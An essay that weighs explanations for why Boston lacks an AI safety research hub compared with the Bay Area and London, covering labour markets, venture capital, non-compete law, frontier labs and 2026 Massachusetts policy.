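A professor may train a dozen doctoral students in a career, but the university needs only one of them to replace the professor. Grants usually last a few years, so a university can't promise a permanent job to a researcher it hires with grant money. Most of the AI safety researchers at Boston's universities are in fixed-term posts and will have to leave.

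In 2026 the region's universities and hospitals were struggling with the Trump administration's cuts to research funding, according to *Boston seizes on California billionaire tax to lure AI talent*, a Bloomberg News story in Accounting Today. In response, the Massachusetts Senate proposed $100 million in temporary support in its *Economic Development Bill* (2026), partly to keep graduate and postdoctoral researchers. But the money is for public institutions, and Harvard, MIT and Northeastern are private, so none of the laboratories with a record in AI safety would qualify.

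But university posts in Berkeley are just as temporary, and researchers who leave a laboratory there can often find another employer nearby. Universities' hiring practices explain why researchers leave university jobs, but those in Boston then leave the area because it lacks other employers.

### AI jobs, investors and biotechnology

Boston's shortage of AI safety jobs may be a small part of a general weakness in its AI industry. Cities with many AI companies have more people who could move into safety work and more firms that might employ them. If this is the main cause, cities with more AI jobs should be more likely to have an AI safety hub.

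The University of Maryland and two partners counted advertisements for jobs that require technical skills to create or use AI models. Axios' *Boston outpaced by other AI hotspots, analysis finds* reports the early 2024 rates below. The last column is a rough judgement of each area's standing in AI safety.

| Area | AI job advertisements per 100,000 residents | AI safety hub |
|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 142.4 | Yes, as part of the Bay Area |
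| Seattle | 74.4 | No |
| San Francisco | 49.3 | Yes |
| Austin | 39.9 | No |
| Washington, D.C. | 35.3 | Yes, mainly for policy |
| Atlanta | 19.0 | No |
| Boston | 17.8 | A smaller one |
| United States | 11.7 | |

Boston's rate was about 50% above the national rate, but San Francisco's was nearly three times Boston's and San Jose's was eight times Boston's. Still, the table gives little support to the labour-market explanation, because Seattle did not become a hub despite having over four times Boston's rate, and Washington became one with half of Seattle's rate.

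Accounting Today reported in 2026 that half of the 20 most valuable venture-backed American AI companies had a co-founder who attended MIT or Harvard, but none had its headquarters in Massachusetts. Cursor, whose founders were MIT students, and Scale AI, whose founder left MIT after his first year, are in San Francisco. OpenEvidence moved from Massachusetts to Miami, according to The Boston Globe (2026). The Globe names the music generator Suno and the model builder Liquid AI among the few major AI companies the state has produced.

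These founders had no particular connection with effective altruism or its donors, but they left Boston much as the safety researchers did, so the cause is unlikely to lie only in the AI safety community. Founders often mention investors, especially those willing to back a company early. The gap between the venture capital raised in California and in Massachusetts was more than five times as large in 2025 as in 2005. The wider gap shows how much more money a founder could now find in California, but funding in Massachusetts need not have collapsed, because the gap would also have grown fivefold if funding in both states had grown fivefold.

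Biotechnology may also have drawn scientists, investors and office space away from AI. If so, AI activity in Boston should increase when biotechnology is weak. In 2026 the industry was in a slump, and both Anthropic and the software developer Blitzy leased space at One Kendall Square, as Adams reported. But two leases are little evidence, and biotechnology could well attract AI employers instead. Cambridge Day reported that Anthropic's president cited the life scientists who use Claude as a reason for coming to Cambridge, so biotechnology has brought at least some AI jobs to the area.

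### The argument about non-compete contracts

Boston had already fallen behind California in technology once. Companies along Route 128, the highway around the city, once had more venture capital than those in Silicon Valley, and some were among the largest technology firms in the country. By 1975 Silicon Valley had more high-technology jobs, and by the early 1980s it attracted more venture capital.

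AnnaLee Saxenian, in a 1994 book, attributed this to business culture. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often and took what they had learned with them, while those on Route 128 tended to spend their careers inside large companies that did most things themselves. Gilson thought the law had helped to create these cultures. His argument runs as follows:

1. Much of an engineer's most valuable knowledge is skill gained through experience, which is hard to write down.
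2. Such knowledge therefore spreads mainly when people change employers or start companies.
3. A non-compete contract stops an employee from joining or starting a rival for some time after leaving.
4. Massachusetts courts enforced these contracts, while California had refused to since the 1870s, for reasons unrelated to technology.
5. Firms in Silicon Valley therefore learned more from one another, and new ones formed more easily.

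Men in California's computer industry were 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian, according to the Cato Institute. This evidence is only suggestive, because both groups live under California law and the difference could come from the industry. Comparing computer workers in California and Massachusetts would be more informative.

Massachusetts reformed its non-compete law for contracts signed from 1 October 2018. *Down the Garden Leave Path* (2021) recounts that the people who began the campaign wanted a ban but got a law that confirmed employers' right to use non-competes. The law generally limits the restriction to 12 months and requires the employer to pay at least half the employee's salary during that time, an arrangement known as garden leave. According to JD Supra, it also exempts some people, including students in short-term jobs and employees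 who have been laid off. A student on a CBAI fellowship would probably be exempt.

The law lets an employer and employee agree on some other benefit instead of garden leave, and doesn't require it to be worth as much. An engineer on $200,000 would be due $100,000 for a year of garden leave but might have accepted a much smaller signing bonus instead. In 2026 Governor Maura Healey proposed that the alternative also be worth half the salary, and that the employer and employee negotiate it when the job ends.

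Employers objected to the non-compete change. Brooke Thomson (2026), president of the employers' association Associated Industries of Massachusetts (AIM), argued in *AIM Backs Economic Development Bill; Opposes Non-Compete Changes* that life sciences and advanced manufacturing depend on protecting trade secrets. She also argued that rival states such as Texas and North Carolina enforce non-competes without requiring garden leave. In August, AIM (2026) told its members that the change was effectively dead for the session because both chambers of the legislature had left it out of their bills.

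Thomson's examples also weaken the theory that non-competes held Boston back. Austin, Texas, had more than twice Boston's rate of AI job advertisements in early 2024, and Raleigh, North Carolina, was slightly ahead of Boston. English courts enforce reasonable non-competes, yet London became a centre of AI research.

The 2018 reform is a poor test of the theory because it changed so little, and Boston's AI companies would have had other problems. A more basic problem is that Gilson's theory concerns people who leave one local employer to join or start another, and Boston had almost no AI safety employers to leave. California's refusal to enforce non-competes may have harmed Boston indirectly, by helping Silicon Valley grow rich decades before OpenAI started there. But Gilson warned that other states might not be able to repeat California's success by copying its rule.

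### Moving to join friends and colleagues

People also move because people they know have moved. In the summer of 2022, student organisers from many universities gathered in Berkeley, largely because each expected the others to be there. Some rationalists had already tried to turn Berkeley's Ward Street into a neighbourhood of their own. In 2017 one of them advertised a three-bedroom house there for $4,100 a month, hoping others from the community would rent it.

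In a 2017 report that Ruby cites, CFAR, the Berkeley centre that teaches reasoning skills, found that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors that a workshop participant's expected impact had increased. The move may have helped people find collaborators. But people willing to cross the country after a workshop are probably more committed than those who go home, so they might have had more impact wherever they lived.

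Founders outside AI safety also leave the area to start companies. Jesse Zhang, a Harvard graduate, put his company Decagon in San Francisco because he wanted a more established start-up community. Cody Coleman studied at MIT but started Coactive AI in California, where he found researchers and staff more easily, though he told Bloomberg that he would consider expanding in Boston.

FLI's early volunteers and HAIST's first members met regularly, but many of the leading ones left Boston when they found jobs in other cities. Friendships may decide which of several good jobs a person accepts, but they seldom keep people in a city where they have no job.

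### What London had that Boston lacked

London is the best comparison because it is also thousands of miles from Silicon Valley and near several leading universities. DeepMind started there in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014 but kept it based in London, so researchers could work at a leading AI lab without leaving England. In 2023 the British government set up its AI safety institute, which gave safety researchers a second large employer. Anthropic and OpenAI then expanded in London, which already had many experienced people to recruit.

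Boston has no equivalent of DeepMind, meaning a company that came out of MIT or Harvard around the same time, reached the frontier, and stayed in Massachusetts after a larger company bought it. Several of the people needed to build one seem to have attended those universities, given how many AI companies their former students founded. Liquid AI is perhaps the closest, since it builds its own models, but it is not a frontier lab.

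Boston was very unlikely to get an equivalent of the British institute, because national governments tend to put such bodies near their capitals. The American one is near Washington. Massachusetts could pay for its own testing centre, but a state has less to offer AI companies than a national government does in return for access to their unreleased models.

London had other advantages too. It is a national capital and many times larger than Boston. Oxford, an hour away by train, had the Future of Humanity Institute and much of the early effective altruism movement. Nobody can say how much of London's success was due to DeepMind alone. Boston had strong universities but neither the lab nor the government institute, which roughly matches its labour market, since the area trains researchers but employs few of them.

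### Ranking the explanations

The six explanations have very different amounts of support:

1. Frontier labs explain the most. Their headquarters match the Bay Area and London, and they are among the largest employers of safety researchers. Washington is an exception, but people there mainly work on policy and want to be near the federal government.
2. The early organisations and their donors come next. They explain why so many nonprofits are in Berkeley in particular, and the first of them arrived before the labs existed.
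3. The wish to join friends and colleagues has kept the Bay Area community together, though it did not start it and was not enough to keep people in Boston.
4. Donors did pay for teaching in Boston and for more research elsewhere, but they may have been responding to where researchers already lived.
5. Boston's wider labour market is a mixed case. The difference in investment is large and probably important, while the evidence about biotechnology and non-competes is weak.
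6. Universities' lack of permanent posts is certainly real, but it is common to all the places in the comparison and so explains the least about their differences.

The second, third and fourth explanations are hard to separate. Donors brought MIRI to California, MIRI attracted people who wanted to work near it, and donors later found those people easiest to fund. Because each step partly caused the next, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the effect. The effects of frontier labs and investors are also hard to separate, because a company that needs billions of dollars tends to start near people who can provide the money.

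Anthropic's Cambridge office may provide a partial test of whether labs attract other safety employers. The case that they do will be stronger if the company moves safety researchers there and small nonprofits open nearby within a few years. If it hires only engineers and salespeople, the office will provide little evidence either way.

### What Massachusetts is offering AI companies in 2026

State officials have worried about losing the companies that Massachusetts universities produce. In 2024, Governor Healey proposed investing $100 million in AI and did not want ideas from local universities to be "commercialized elsewhere", according to Axios' *Healey admin's AI blueprint for Massachusetts starts to take shape* (2024). That December, the state launched an AI Hub to support start-ups, joint research and training, according to Senator Mike Moore's *Governor Announces Massachusetts AI Hub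 to Advance Innovation* (2024).

Local companies joined the effort in January 2026 by forming the Massachusetts AI Coalition. Its founders include the fitness tracker maker Whoop, the betting company DraftKings, and Suno. They want to double the number of local companies worth at least $1 billion within five years. The Boston Globe puts that number below 100 and Bloomberg puts it at about 120, possibly because Bloomberg also counts biotechnology companies.

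The coalition plans to give young companies a recruiter, a job board and cheaper legal and accounting services. Founders who promise to stay in Massachusetts for at least six months can also get free graphics processors and a shared office. Ryan Durkin, the Whoop executive who leads the coalition, thinks a company with ten employees finds it very hard to leave. The same may be true of a research nonprofit. Some of CBAI's former fellows have started a research group that could use the free office and processors, but the coalition is looking for future billion-dollar companies.

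Californians were due to vote in November 2026 on a one-time 5% tax on personal assets above $1 billion, which gave Massachusetts a chance to attract start-up founders. A founder's shares can be worth billions before anyone can sell them, so some founders feared a bill they couldn't pay. Massachusetts charges an extra 4% tax on income above $1 million, so people owe it only on money they have received. Healey met Anthropic and the start-up investor Y Combinator in San Francisco that year, and Y Combinator was looking into an office in Cambridge.

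The governor also filed an economic development bill in April. The state's page on the *Mass Wins Act* lists $75 million for applied AI, at least $50 million from the state pension board to attract international capital, and tax credits worth $10 million a year for employers who offer internships. The bill would authorise $305 million in total capital spending, according to the summary *Mass Wins* (2026). The Senate's version, which passed on 23 July, would authorise $575.4 million. In August the two chambers were still negotiating a final text, which they could pass later in the year.

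Little of this money would go to AI safety employers. "Applied AI" means using AI in hospitals, factories and laboratories, and Boston's leaders chose it partly because they accept that California will keep building the most powerful models. If safety jobs exist mainly because of frontier labs, a strategy built around the labs' customers will create few of those jobs. The internship credit might help a company hire a student from MAIA, but an income tax credit is usually worth little to a charity, which pays no income tax.

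The Massachusetts Senate bill would require large frontier developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, submit to outside audits and undergo independent safety tests every four months. The attorney general could sue companies that broke the safety rules. The tests would create work for safety researchers, but METR or another Berkeley organisation could do them just as well, because the Senate's account of the bill includes no requirement that testers be in the state.

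Boston can benefit without matching San Francisco, and a small office can grow. In 2024 Anthropic leased only 15,000 square feet in New York, less than it has now leased in Cambridge. Two years later it leased an entire 466,000-square-foot building in New York, according to The Real Deal. The same may not happen in Cambridge, since New York is a much larger city.

### Whether the field should concentrate or spread

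Some people doubt that Boston needs more AI safety employers, because they think each person who stays there makes the main hubs slightly less useful. A researcher in Berkeley can hear over lunch about failed experiments that may never be published. Employers in a large hub can interview more qualified people without asking them to move. Researchers also take less risk there, because if a nonprofit loses its grant, its staff can look for work at others nearby. In a small hub, they might have to move to another city.

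Supporters of more hubs worry mainly about people who cannot move. A 22-year-old can go to Berkeley for a summer, but a 45-year-old security engineer with a family in Boston probably can't, even if the work seems important. The field loses such people just when it needs experienced managers and founders.

They also worry that people who work, live and socialise together will come to think alike. Researchers in Britain and the Bay Area already have somewhat different priorities, and arguments between them can expose mistakes that either group might miss alone. Boston is less certain to add a third point of view, because its groups have the same main funder as many Californian ones and invite many of the same speakers.

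The Bay Area's high costs are a weaker reason to choose Boston than to choose most other cities, because Boston is expensive too, as are New York and London. An organisation that cared mainly about rent would do better in a cheaper place such as Bellingham. To start a new hub, somebody also has to find an office, raise money and persuade the first tenants to come, and the people who can do this well could usually be running a research organisation instead.

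In 2022 effective altruists argued over whether to make the East Coast the movement's American centre. Supporters pointed to its universities, biosecurity work in Boston and Baltimore, and the government in Washington. Critics replied that Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart for people to meet every week, and that a new organisation there would lack easy access to funders and collaborators. Existing organisations might each have lost weeks or months of work in a coordinated move. Even some people who preferred life in Boston thought those who worked on AI should stay near the labs.

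The two sides disagree less about Boston than about smaller cities. A new hub needs an office to attract people, but donors won't pay for one until people are there. Boston already has the people, which solves part of the problem. An office there would take few people away from Berkeley, because many of its users would already have decided to stay in Boston. Steven Byrnes, the former Draper physicist, had grants to live on when he turned to AI safety. Someone in his position without a grant might have had to choose between working in AI safety and staying in Boston.
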